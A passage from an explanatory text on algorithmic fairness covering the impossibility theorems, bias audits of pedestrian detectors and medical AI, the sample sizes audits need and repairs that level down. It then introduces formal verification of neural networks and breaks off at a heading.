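| Ill patients | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill patients referred | 1,800 | 900 |
| Healthy patients | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Healthy patients referred | 450 | 225 |
| False-alarm rate | 5.6% | 2.5% |

A healthy person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B. A developer can remove this disparity only by creating another. The table below shows what happens when the developer makes two of the three measures equal.

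| Measures made equal | Measure left unequal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (10%) and predictive value (80%) | False-alarm rate | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Miss rate (10%) and false-alarm rate (2.5%) | Predictive value | 90% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (2.5%) and predictive value (80%) | Miss rate | 60% | 10% |

The developer could produce the 60% miss rate simply by discarding five in nine of group A's referrals at random, which would spare 250 healthy patients an appointment but leave another 1,000 ill patients undetected.

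The same equation accounts for much of the COMPAS disparity. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and miss rates were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Requiring equal selection rates causes similar problems. If the retina system referred 1,125 people from each group, it would miss at least 875 of the 2,000 ill people in group A, however accurate it was. If it referred 2,250 from each group, at least 1,250 of those from group B would be healthy. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) therefore recommends comparing base rates before requiring equal selection rates.

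Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for systems that produce scores. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and so do healthy patients. Call the average score y for ill patients and x for healthy ones. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

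For group A this is 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, and for group B it is 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1. The only solution to both is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the system predicts perfectly, giving every healthy patient a score of 0 and every ill patient a score of 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a doctor who estimates the risks by eye.

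Matsui Smola and Smola extended these results. They sort the common definitions into three families: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in each group. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can fully satisfy at most one family. They also proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, even when base rates are equal, because the groups can still differ in a way the checklist doesn't cover. They count any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would object to. The proof therefore limits what an auditor can certify but doesn't show that every system treats somebody badly.

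### How far the theorems reach

The conflicts proved by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues arise only when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A system that never raises a false alarm also avoids the conflict in Chouldechova's equation, even if it misses some ill patients, because its false-alarm rate is zero in both groups. This exception does not apply to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because a larger share of the patients the system did not refer would be ill in group A than in group B, so the scores could not be calibrated.

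The base rates in the equation come from records, which may be wrong. If doctors have overlooked a disease more often in women, the records understate how common it is among women, and a system calibrated to those records will underestimate their risk. The theorems also treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption because people may change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them, which matters more for loans or crime than for eye disease.

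The theorems also do not cover definitions that do not compare group averages, such as individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists among the causal definitions, requires a person's result to be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to another group.

Pedestrian detection is the most important exception to the theorems for driverless cars. The theorems concern systems that sort people into those who have a condition and those who do not, whereas a pedestrian detector sorts parts of an image into people and everything else. Every child and every adult in front of the car is a true case, so the base rate is 100% in both groups. Neither group has a false-alarm rate, because false alarms come from things such as shadows, which belong to neither group.

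The theorems therefore allow a detector to have equal miss rates for children and adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that for pedestrian detection, equal selection rates and equal detection of true cases both reduce to the difference in miss rates between groups. They left out a third common measure, which requires data on false alarms for each group, because the images contained unlabelled people and detecting one would have counted as a false alarm.

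The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children more often than adults, and a manufacturer could not excuse such a gap by citing an impossibility theorem. Children are harder to detect because they look smaller in the image, but this is an engineering problem that developers could address by, for instance, making the detector more sensitive to small figures. That would probably cause more false alarms and needless braking, to the detriment of passengers and following traffic.

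The conflict returns when the car predicts what pedestrians will do. Suppose 20% of children waiting at a kerb step into the road, and 10% of adults do. Each group now has a false-alarm rate, because some of its members stay put. If the prediction software has the same predictive value and miss rate as the retina system, the car will brake needlessly for 5.6% of the children who stay put and 2.5% of the adults who do. The theorems would also apply to a weapon that classifies people as combatants or civilians.

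### Responses to the conflict

One response is to accept approximate equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They calculated which combinations of miss rate, false-alarm rate and predictive value are possible if each may differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. They found many when the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, though fewer for base rates of 10% and 20% than for 40% and 50%.

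The retina system already meets this tolerance, since its false-alarm rates differ by 3.1 points. If its developers raised its predictive value to 98% and cut its miss rate to 1%, the false-alarm rates would fall to 0.51% and 0.22%, a difference of 0.3 points, but their ratio would still be 2.25. As long as the groups have equal predictive values and miss rates, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so improving accuracy doesn't reduce it.

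This partly explains why Kleinberg and colleagues sound more pessimistic about approximate fairness. They proved that a system can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They limit the ratio between the groups' rates, whereas Bell and colleagues limit the difference. Differences are useful to a hospital estimating how many needless appointments to expect. But a healthy patient in group A could reasonably object to having more than twice the risk of a false alarm.

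Bell and colleagues also looked for approximately fair selections in five real datasets. They found one at every selection size they tried for loan defaults in Taiwan, where the base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men. They found none for a Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4% for female students and 11% for male students. They made these selections knowing the true outcomes, so they showed that fair selections can exist, but not that a developer could train a model to make them.

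Another response is to choose the measure according to the harm that errors could cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false-alarm rates for decisions to detain people. For a score that a doctor interprets with a single threshold, it recommends calibration. The seriousness of an error can also depend on what follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that false alarms about reoffending seem unfair if they lead to prison but not if they lead to helpful services. For the driverless car at the kerb, a false alarm causes needless braking but a miss could cause a death, so equal miss rates should take priority.

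Enforcing the chosen measure can violate another definition of fairness or make predictions worse. A developer can often equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold. For example, the retina system might refer patients in group A above a score of 40% and patients in group B above 30%. Two patients who both score 35% would then get different treatment because of their group, which violates anti-classification. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, also cites work showing that equalising measures can mean making predictions worse for one group without improving them for anyone else. If a car's detector misses 2% of adults and 5% of children, its developer could equalise the rates by making it miss 5% of adults, which would leave adults less safe and children no safer.

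A third view is that the measures conflict because they answer different questions. A doctor with a referred patient wants the predictive value, which is how likely that patient is to be ill. An ill patient wants the miss rate, which is how likely the system was to miss the illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even the principle of treating like cases alike supports both kinds of measure. It could mean that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend, or that people who are equally likely to reoffend should get the same score.

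Some philosophers go further and argue that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Suppose that in both of two groups, 50% of patients in a high-risk band are ill and 10% of those in a low-risk band are. The retina system refers everyone in the high-risk band and nobody in the low-risk band. If half of one group and a quarter of the other are in the high-risk band, the false-alarm rates are 36% and 16%, and the miss rates are 17% and 38%. But the scores are calibrated, and the system applies the same rule to everyone. Brian Hedden used a similar argument to conclude that calibration is the only one of these statistical measures that fairness requires. Deborah Hellman had already argued that calibration is a poor measure of fairness, because a calibrated score bears on what people should believe, whereas fairness concerns what they do.

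Pfohl and colleagues support part of Hedden's argument by showing that even the best possible model will usually have different error rates in groups whose health differs. Unequal error rates are therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a defect. But developers still have to set a threshold, and some people will bear the resulting errors. Considering harm gives developers a reason to prefer one measure for a particular use, whereas knowing that the measures answer different questions does not.

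### Which claims can be tested

The table sorts some typical claims, assuming that the groups in the diagnostic claims have different base rates.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our diagnostic system has equal miss rates, false-alarm rates and predictive values" | Impossible, unless it never raises a false alarm | Chouldechova's equation |
| "Our imperfect risk score is calibrated and has equal average scores for ill patients and for healthy patients" | Impossible | Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem |
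| "Our diagnostic system has equal miss rates and equal false-alarm rates" | Possible | Predictive values can differ |
| "Our diagnostic system's miss rates, false-alarm rates and predictive values differ by at most 5 points" | Sometimes possible | It depends on the base rates and the system's accuracy |
| "Our car detects children as reliably as adults" | Possible, but incomplete | It does not specify the conditions or the permitted difference |
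| "Our system is unbiased" | Too vague to test | It does not specify a measure or the groups |

Naming a measure doesn't always specify it, because people use the same name for different formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides false positives by everyone the system flags and calls the result the false positive rate. Chouldechova divides them by everyone who does not have the condition. For the retina system, the encyclopedia's formula gives 20% in both groups, while Chouldechova's gives 5.6% and 2.5%. A manufacturer could therefore use the encyclopedia's definition to claim equal false positive rates when the rates are unequal by Chouldechova's.

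Developers can also measure many disparities and publish only the smallest. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how choosing a favourable measure can hide unfairness. To prevent this, developers need to record the groups, the formula, the permitted difference or ratio and the operating conditions before they see any results. A testable claim for a driverless car might be that, at crossings in daylight, the detector's miss rate for children 50 metres away is at most 1 percentage point higher than for adults. The claim should also set a maximum miss rate for each group.

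## Auditing for bias and reducing what is found

A bias audit measures disparities using groups, metrics and thresholds stated in advance. To check a claim that a detector's miss rate is at most 1 percentage point higher for children than for adults, auditors need reliable labels, enough children in the test data, and a rule for what to conclude if the result is uncertain.

Two recent documents describe the process. IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE (2024), covers how to select validation data and how to communicate the limits within which an algorithm has been validated. It centres on a "bias profile", a record of the decisions about bias that developers make as they build the system. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), known as TS 12791, covers a system's life from the first plans to disposal.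 It applies to systems that classify things or predict numbers. A pedestrian detector does both when it labels an object as a person and estimates where that person is.

### Planning the measurement

Auditors start by identifying the harm a system could cause, because that determines which errors matter. For a pedestrian detector, the errors that matter are mainly missed pedestrians, while for a system that refers patients to a specialist, both missed cases and false alarms matter.

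They then choose the groups. TS 12791 places identifying stakeholders before any design work. If wheelchair users will be crossing in front of the car and the planned training images contain none, for example, the gap is easiest to fix at this stage.

How an audit sorts people into groups can distort its result. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) tested software that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. Using the same software and photographs, the study sorted the faces by skin tone in two ways, one based on lightness and the balance of blue and yellow, the other on lightness and hue. Among faces in the dark group that the software labelled "surprised", 83% really were surprised under the first method and 12% under the second. The second method put only 52 of the 2,864 test images in the dark group, an average of six or seven for each of the eight emotions, so moving a few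 faces between groups could greatly change the result.

Auditors also have to check the labels they treat as true and the sensors that supply the data. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, a system that copies the doctors will appear to have a low miss rate for women. If a sensor reads less accurately on dark skin, the data contains errors before the software processes it. ISO/IEC separates static testing, which examines the data, from dynamic testing, which runs the model. An audit that uses only dynamic testing can pass a model that reproduces bad labels.

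### How many people the audit needs

The number of people depends on the size of the disparity that the auditors want to be able to find. Two conventions are common. At 5% significance, an audit of two groups with equal miss rates will wrongly report a disparity one time in twenty. At 80% power, an audit will find a real disparity of the chosen size four times in five. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

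n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. For miss rates of 10% and 15%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so telling the two rates apart requires about 680 people per group.

| Miss rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
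|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.15% | 78,000 |

In three of these rows, one group's risk is 1.5 times the other's, but the audit needs over a hundred times as many people at the lowest miss rates as at the highest. Better systems are therefore harder to audit. Auditing a research detector that misses one person in ten takes a few hundred people per group, while auditing a detector good enough for the road may take tens of thousands.

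These figures count only true cases, meaning people the system could miss. For a pedestrian detector, that includes every pedestrian, but for a diagnostic system, it includes only people who have the disease. If 10% of a group has the disease, auditors must examine about 6,800 people from that group to find 680 true cases.

The formula also assumes that observations are independent, but successive images of one pedestrian are correlated. If an audit uses m images of each person and the correlation between a person's results is r, each image counts as only 1 / (1 + (m − 1)r) of an independent observation. With 20 images per person and a correlation of 0.5, auditors would need about 7,100 images of 357 people to match 680 people photographed once each. A manufacturer that reports the number of test images should also report how many people appear in them.

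An audit that samples too few people tends to miss real disparities. With 100 people per group, auditors would detect a difference between rates of 10% and 15% less than one time in five. The rest of the time, they could truthfully report that they found no statistically significant disparity.

### Small and overlapping groups

If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a car would have to pass about 136,000 pedestrians to encounter 680 wheelchair users. Auditors can avoid this by recruiting enough wheelchair users for tests on a closed track, but the volunteers may be easier to detect there than people on a crowded street at dusk.

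Auditing combinations of groups requires many more people. Two age groups, two genders and three ranges of skin tone make 12 combinations, and testing each by day and by night makes 24. At 680 people each, the audit needs more than 16,000 people. More comparisons also make false findings more likely. Across 20 independent comparisons with no real disparities, a 5% significance threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one false finding. The simplest correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, but this raises the number of people needed per group from 680 to about 1,300.

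Audits that use broader groups need fewer people but can hide disparities. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, tested four kinds of neural network on two collections of skin photographs. The gap between the best and worst groups in the share of true cases detected averaged 21 percentage points with three skin-tone groups and 29 with six. Splitting a group can widen the gap but can't narrow it, because the group's rate is an average of the rates of its parts, and at least one part must be as bad as the average or worse. Chance also tends to widen the gap, since results vary more in smaller groups. Paxton and colleagues acknowledge that a few errors had a large effect in some of their groups. The six-group figure may therefore exaggerate the disparity, while the three-group figure may hide part of it.

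### Testing by condition and deciding

Auditors have to compare groups within each operating condition, because different groups may appear in different conditions. In one invented example, a detector misses children more often than adults both by day and by night.

| | Missed by day | Missed by night | Share of images taken at night | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 5% | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
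| Children | 8% | 30% | 20% | 12.4% |

The overall miss rates are almost equal only because most of the children appear in daylight.

After measuring the disparity, auditors report how uncertain it is. Suppose the detector misses 15% of children (105 of 700) and 10% of adults (70 of 700). The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 8.5 points. If auditors repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

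The decision depends on a threshold that the developer has already set. If the permitted difference is 10 points, the detector passes, because the whole interval, 1.5 to 8.5, is below 10. If it is 1 point, the detector fails. If it is 5 points, the audit is inconclusive and the auditors need data on more people. TS 12791 places acceptance criteria in the planning phase, which makes it harder for a developer to choose a 10-point threshold after seeing the interval.

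Under this rule, an audit with too few people cannot pass just because it found no disparity, since a small sample gives a wide interval. But the rule can require a large sample. If the detector really misses 2% of children and 2% of adults, the audit needs about 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is at most 1 percentage point.

### What audits of pedestrian detectors have found

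In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) ran an early test of whether object detectors detect pedestrians equally well across skin tones. They sorted the pedestrians in BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes, into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. They kept only people who took up at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller figures.

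They scored the detectors by average precision, counting a detection only if the predicted box overlapped the true box by a set amount. At a required overlap of 75%, eight models averaged 67.1% for people with lighter skin and 55.9% for people with darker skin. At 50%, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%. The models apparently found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around people with darker skin. This matters for a car if it puts people outside the lane they are standing in, but it is a different failure from failing to detect them.

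The test images contained only 100 people with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculated that their scores for this group were accurate only to within 17 points, which is more than the disparity they found. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin. They took some reassurance from finding the gap in model after model, but they tested every model on the same 100 people, so the results were not independent. The gap remained when they excluded people who were partly hidden, so those people did not explain it. At night the gap reversed, but that result is based on only 15 people with darker skin.

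In a larger study, Li, Sarro and colleagues changed their conclusion about skin tone between preprint and publication. For the 2023 preprint, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, they tested the eight detectors mentioned earlier, using 8,311 images from four collections. By April 2024 they had changed the title to *Bias Behind the Wheel* and put the emphasis on age.

| Average difference in miss rate | Preprint | Published version |
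|---|---|---|
| Between children and adults | 19.7 points | 20.1 points |
| Between dark-skinned and light-skinned people | 7.5 points | 0.4 points, not statistically significant |

Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, account for the whole skin-tone disparity in the preprint. Each missed 38.78% of dark-skinned people, and their gaps were 31 and 28 percentage points. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a point. Identical miss rates from two different detectors are odd, and an auditor might have checked those results first. In the published version, both detectors miss about 2% to 5% of dark-skinned people at every level of image contrast. All four general-purpose detectors in the test, including these two, miss light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned ones, in both dry weather and rain.

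The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor, had already cited the earlier result as a credible risk of harm. The published study does not prove that detectors treat skin tones equally either, because with 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned people, and miss rates around 30%, a test of one detector would often fail to reveal a gap of less than 5 percentage points.

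The finding about children is much stronger. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and a gap of 20 points is far larger than chance could produce with 591 children. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the best detectors, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, while PRNet, one of the worst, missed about 44% and 61%. Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults at random and the gap remained, so the imbalance in numbers did not create it. This check does not establish whether the 591 children are typical.

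At night, the detectors missed women more often than men. In rain, three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians no longer had a statistically significant age gap, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may slightly reduce bias. But every miss rate they report for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that only about 20 children appeared in those images. PRNet's age gap grew in rain, from 20.4 to 21.7 percentage points, and lost its significance only because there were so few children.

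Auditing for bias against overlapping groups, such as dark-skinned children, is nearly impossible with these images. Children make up 3% of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled, and dark-skinned people make up 22% of those with a skin-tone label. If the two traits are independent, about one pedestrian in 150 is a dark-skinned child, and finding 680 of them would take about 100,000 labelled pedestrians.

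Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues did have a sample of that size. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (September 2025), they tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They calculated each pedestrian's posture from the positions of 17 joints already recorded in the dataset, instead of asking people to label it. The main results below are averaged over the detectors at one confidence setting.

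| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together, compared with legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with seen from behind | 6.3 points higher |
| Seen from the side, compared with seen from the front | 3.0 points higher |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, compared with visible | 21.1 points higher |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, compared with visible | 12.2 points higher |
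| Eye, ear or nose hidden, compared with visible | 4.7 points higher |

Body orientation is not a legally protected characteristic, but it matters for safety because people crossing the road are usually side-on to approaching cars. The result for hidden legs may also apply to children, since a parked car hides more of a short person. The posture gaps barely changed when Khoshkdahan and colleagues excluded small figures, so size does not explain them.

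With nearly 200,000 people, even trivial differences become statistically significant. The researchers therefore also reported Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference regardless of the number of people. It averaged 0.16 for leg position, below their threshold of 0.2 for a notable difference. Auditors should be careful with this measure when errors are rare, because miss rates of 1% and 2% give an h of only 0.08 even though one group faces twice the risk.

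These studies tested publicly available detectors on single camera images, so they did not measure the risk from a driverless car in service. Such a car follows people through a series of images and may also use lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less than a camera, and radar does not depend on visible colour. These sensors could therefore reduce a disparity based on skin tone or lighting. They might do less for children, who are also smaller targets for a laser or radar beam. To find out, auditors would need each group's miss rate for the complete set of sensors and software, which only the manufacturer can easily measure. The public studies are good evidence about which groups and postures to test first.

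### A sensor, a label and a model in medicine

Medical researchers have traced disparities to three different sources. The first is a sensor. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. Among patients whose oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

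A machine that adjusts a patient's oxygen automatically would inherit this error. If it increased the supply only when the reading fell below 92%, it would leave all of those patients without extra oxygen, however good its software was. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people across a range of skin tones, up from ten people in its earlier guidance.

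Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, traced the bias to the label the algorithm was trained to predict. US hospitals used the algorithm to select patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to predict who would need care, but they trained it to predict each patient's costs. The US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. At the score that automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

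The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. An audit that checked its predictions only against actual costs would have passed it, and more training data with the same label would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with separate records of the patients' health.

In the third example, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the networks reported "no finding" for patients who were ill. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, they reported that this error was more common for women, Black patients, young patients and those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Patients in two under-served groups, such as Hispanic women,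 often had even higher error rates.

The cause is less certain than in the other two cases. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that errors in the labels and differences between the groups' data could produce the same pattern. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) answered part of this objection by comparing newer models with qualified radiologists. The models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than the radiologists did, with Black women among the worst affected, so the problem is probably not just that those patients' X-rays are harder to read.

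### Repairs and the evidence for them

The right fix depends on the source of the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to replace the label with one that combined cost and health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. An oximeter needs better optics or a correction tested on people with dark skin. A detector trained on few images of children probably needs more of them, especially images of children who are far away.

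New data are expensive, so developers often try to get more from the data they have. In reweighting, they make errors on one group count for more during training. The training algorithm adjusts the network to minimise a total error, which for two groups is

L = (a₁ / N₁) × (sum of errors in group 1) + (a₂ / N₂) × (sum of errors in group 2)

where N is the number of people in each group and a is the weight that the developer chooses. Wilson and colleagues applied extra weight to people with darker skin. With a weight of 3, the score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker skin and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter skin. Both groups gained, but the gap narrowed by only about 1 point, less than the variation between training runs.

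Reweighting works less well when the groups are small. Paxton and colleagues found that with six skin-tone groups, ordinary reweighting made the gap in detection much wider for two of their four kinds of network. Their results were steadier when they treated skin tone as a continuous quantity and weighted each image by how often the model failed on similar skin, though one kind of network did not improve consistently. Another common method is augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the images they have, but these copies show only the people already in the data. Cabanas and colleagues tried it for the underrepresented groups in their facial-expression data and found no improvement in fairness on the original test images.

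Further training on more relevant images can reduce one disparity and increase another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, on pictures of pedestrians. At their strictest confidence setting, the gap for leg position fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points and the gap for straight elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. They conclude that the training reduced bias for most attributes. A car manufacturer would have to weigh that improvement against the larger gap for people seen from the side, as someone crossing the road would be.

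Developers can also change the threshold at which a system acts. A hospital could use a different threshold for each group, but this raises the legal and ethical difficulties described earlier. A car cannot do this directly, because it has to detect a person before it can estimate their age. It can instead accept less certain detections from everyone, or only from small figures, though this causes more false alarms. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues lowered the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.25 for the larger model YOLOv12-X, its miss rate fell from 27% to 19% and its gap for leg position fell from 14.8 to 12.1 points.

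Adding another kind of sensor avoids some of these trade-offs because it captures information that the camera does not. It also costs more per vehicle, and the auditors must test the new combination from the beginning.

### When equality makes people worse off

A disparity can be removed by harming the group that was doing better. Philosophers' levelling-down objection is that it is hard to say what good equality has done if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many repair methods permit levelling down because they minimise the gap between groups and ignore how well each group does.

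*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang et al., 2022) compared several methods for reducing bias and found that those that equalised results between groups did so by making performance worse for every group. Methods that aimed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the data.

The table below compares three possible repairs to the hypothetical detector that misses 2% of adults and 5% of children. In this example, one in ten pedestrians is a child.

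| Version | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | People missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 23,000 |
| Repair A | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 50,000 |
| Repair B | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 21,000 |
| Repair C | 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 points | 12,500 |

A developer who minimises the gap will choose repair A, which more than doubles the number of people missed. Repair B is best for children. Repair C misses the fewest people and makes both groups safer, but children are three and a half times as likely as adults to be missed, up from two and a half times.

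The objection rules out repair A but does not settle the choice between B and C. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off will choose B, while someone who counts every life equally will choose C. Equal risk still has some practical value, because a manufacturer has more reason to reduce a risk that its own customers share equally with everyone else. But a developer could get that benefit without harming anyone by setting a maximum miss rate for every group and forbidding any repair that raises a group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum standards of this kind, which they call levelling up.

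For diagnostic systems, a ban on raising any group's error rate can be too strict. If a hospital has a fixed number of specialist appointments, referring more people from one group means referring fewer from another. Any such change helps one group at another's expense, so the levelling-down objection does not apply, and the hospital has to justify how it shares the appointments.

### Whether a repair works at another hospital

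A correction for bias that works in one place can fail in another. Suppose developers choose thresholds for a diagnostic system so that it misses 10% of cases in both group A and group B. At a second hospital, patients in group B tend to arrive later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to see. The unchanged system might miss only 4% of cases in group B there but still miss 10% in group A, so the disparity returns.

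In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained many models on medical images, chiefly chest X-rays from several hospitals and countries, and applied common methods for reducing bias. These methods reduced disparities on new patients from the same source as the training images. However, the models that were fairest on those patients were often no longer the fairest on images from other sources.

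The study also suggests that neural networks, which can detect a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray, may use these traits as shortcuts to a diagnosis. A shortcut that works at one hospital because a disease is more common in one group there can fail at another. Models whose internal calculations contained less information about these traits tended to stay fairer in new places. This gives developers a better way to choose between models when they do not know where the system will be used, although the model they choose could still be unfair at a particular hospital.

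The hospital therefore has to repeat the audit on its own patients. TS 12791 includes re-evaluation and external change among its steps for this reason. But a hospital that sees 100 patients a year from one group with a given disease would need almost seven years to collect the 680 needed to tell a 10% miss rate from a 15% one. Hospitals can get an answer sooner by pooling their results, though the pooled figure may hide a disparity that exists at only one of them.

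## Proving properties of neural networks

An audit tests a system on a sample, so it can miss a failure that the sample does not contain. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. If N is a network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs, the proof establishes that

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y

For example, X might be every combination of speed and distance within certain ranges, and Y might be every output that makes the car brake. Engineers use a program called a verifier to look for the proof. The verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or no answer because it ran out of time.

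### A proof by hand

Many networks repeatedly use a function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of possible values at each step:

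1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so each term lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum of the two terms lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. The method allows this impossible case because it treats the two terms as independent.

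The engineer can get a better bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and repeats this for each part until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. If the engineer had tried to prove that y never exceeds 0.9, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would have been a counterexample, because they give y = 1.

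Verifiers need fewer splits if they start with better bounds. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Substituting this line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which proves the property without any splitting. But straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose as well. They cannot prove that y never exceeds x₁ + x₂, because they still allow y to be 1 when both inputs are 0. Splitting proves it, since neither x₁ − x₂ nor x₂ − x₁ can exceed x₁ + x₂. The best current tools combine the straight-line method, called linear bound propagation, with branch and bound, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

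Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs may need up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges in the example produces four squares, and simple interval bounds prove y ≤ 1 on each. Halving every range produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, and would produce 2³⁰⁷² for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs.

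### ACAS Xu and the first large proofs

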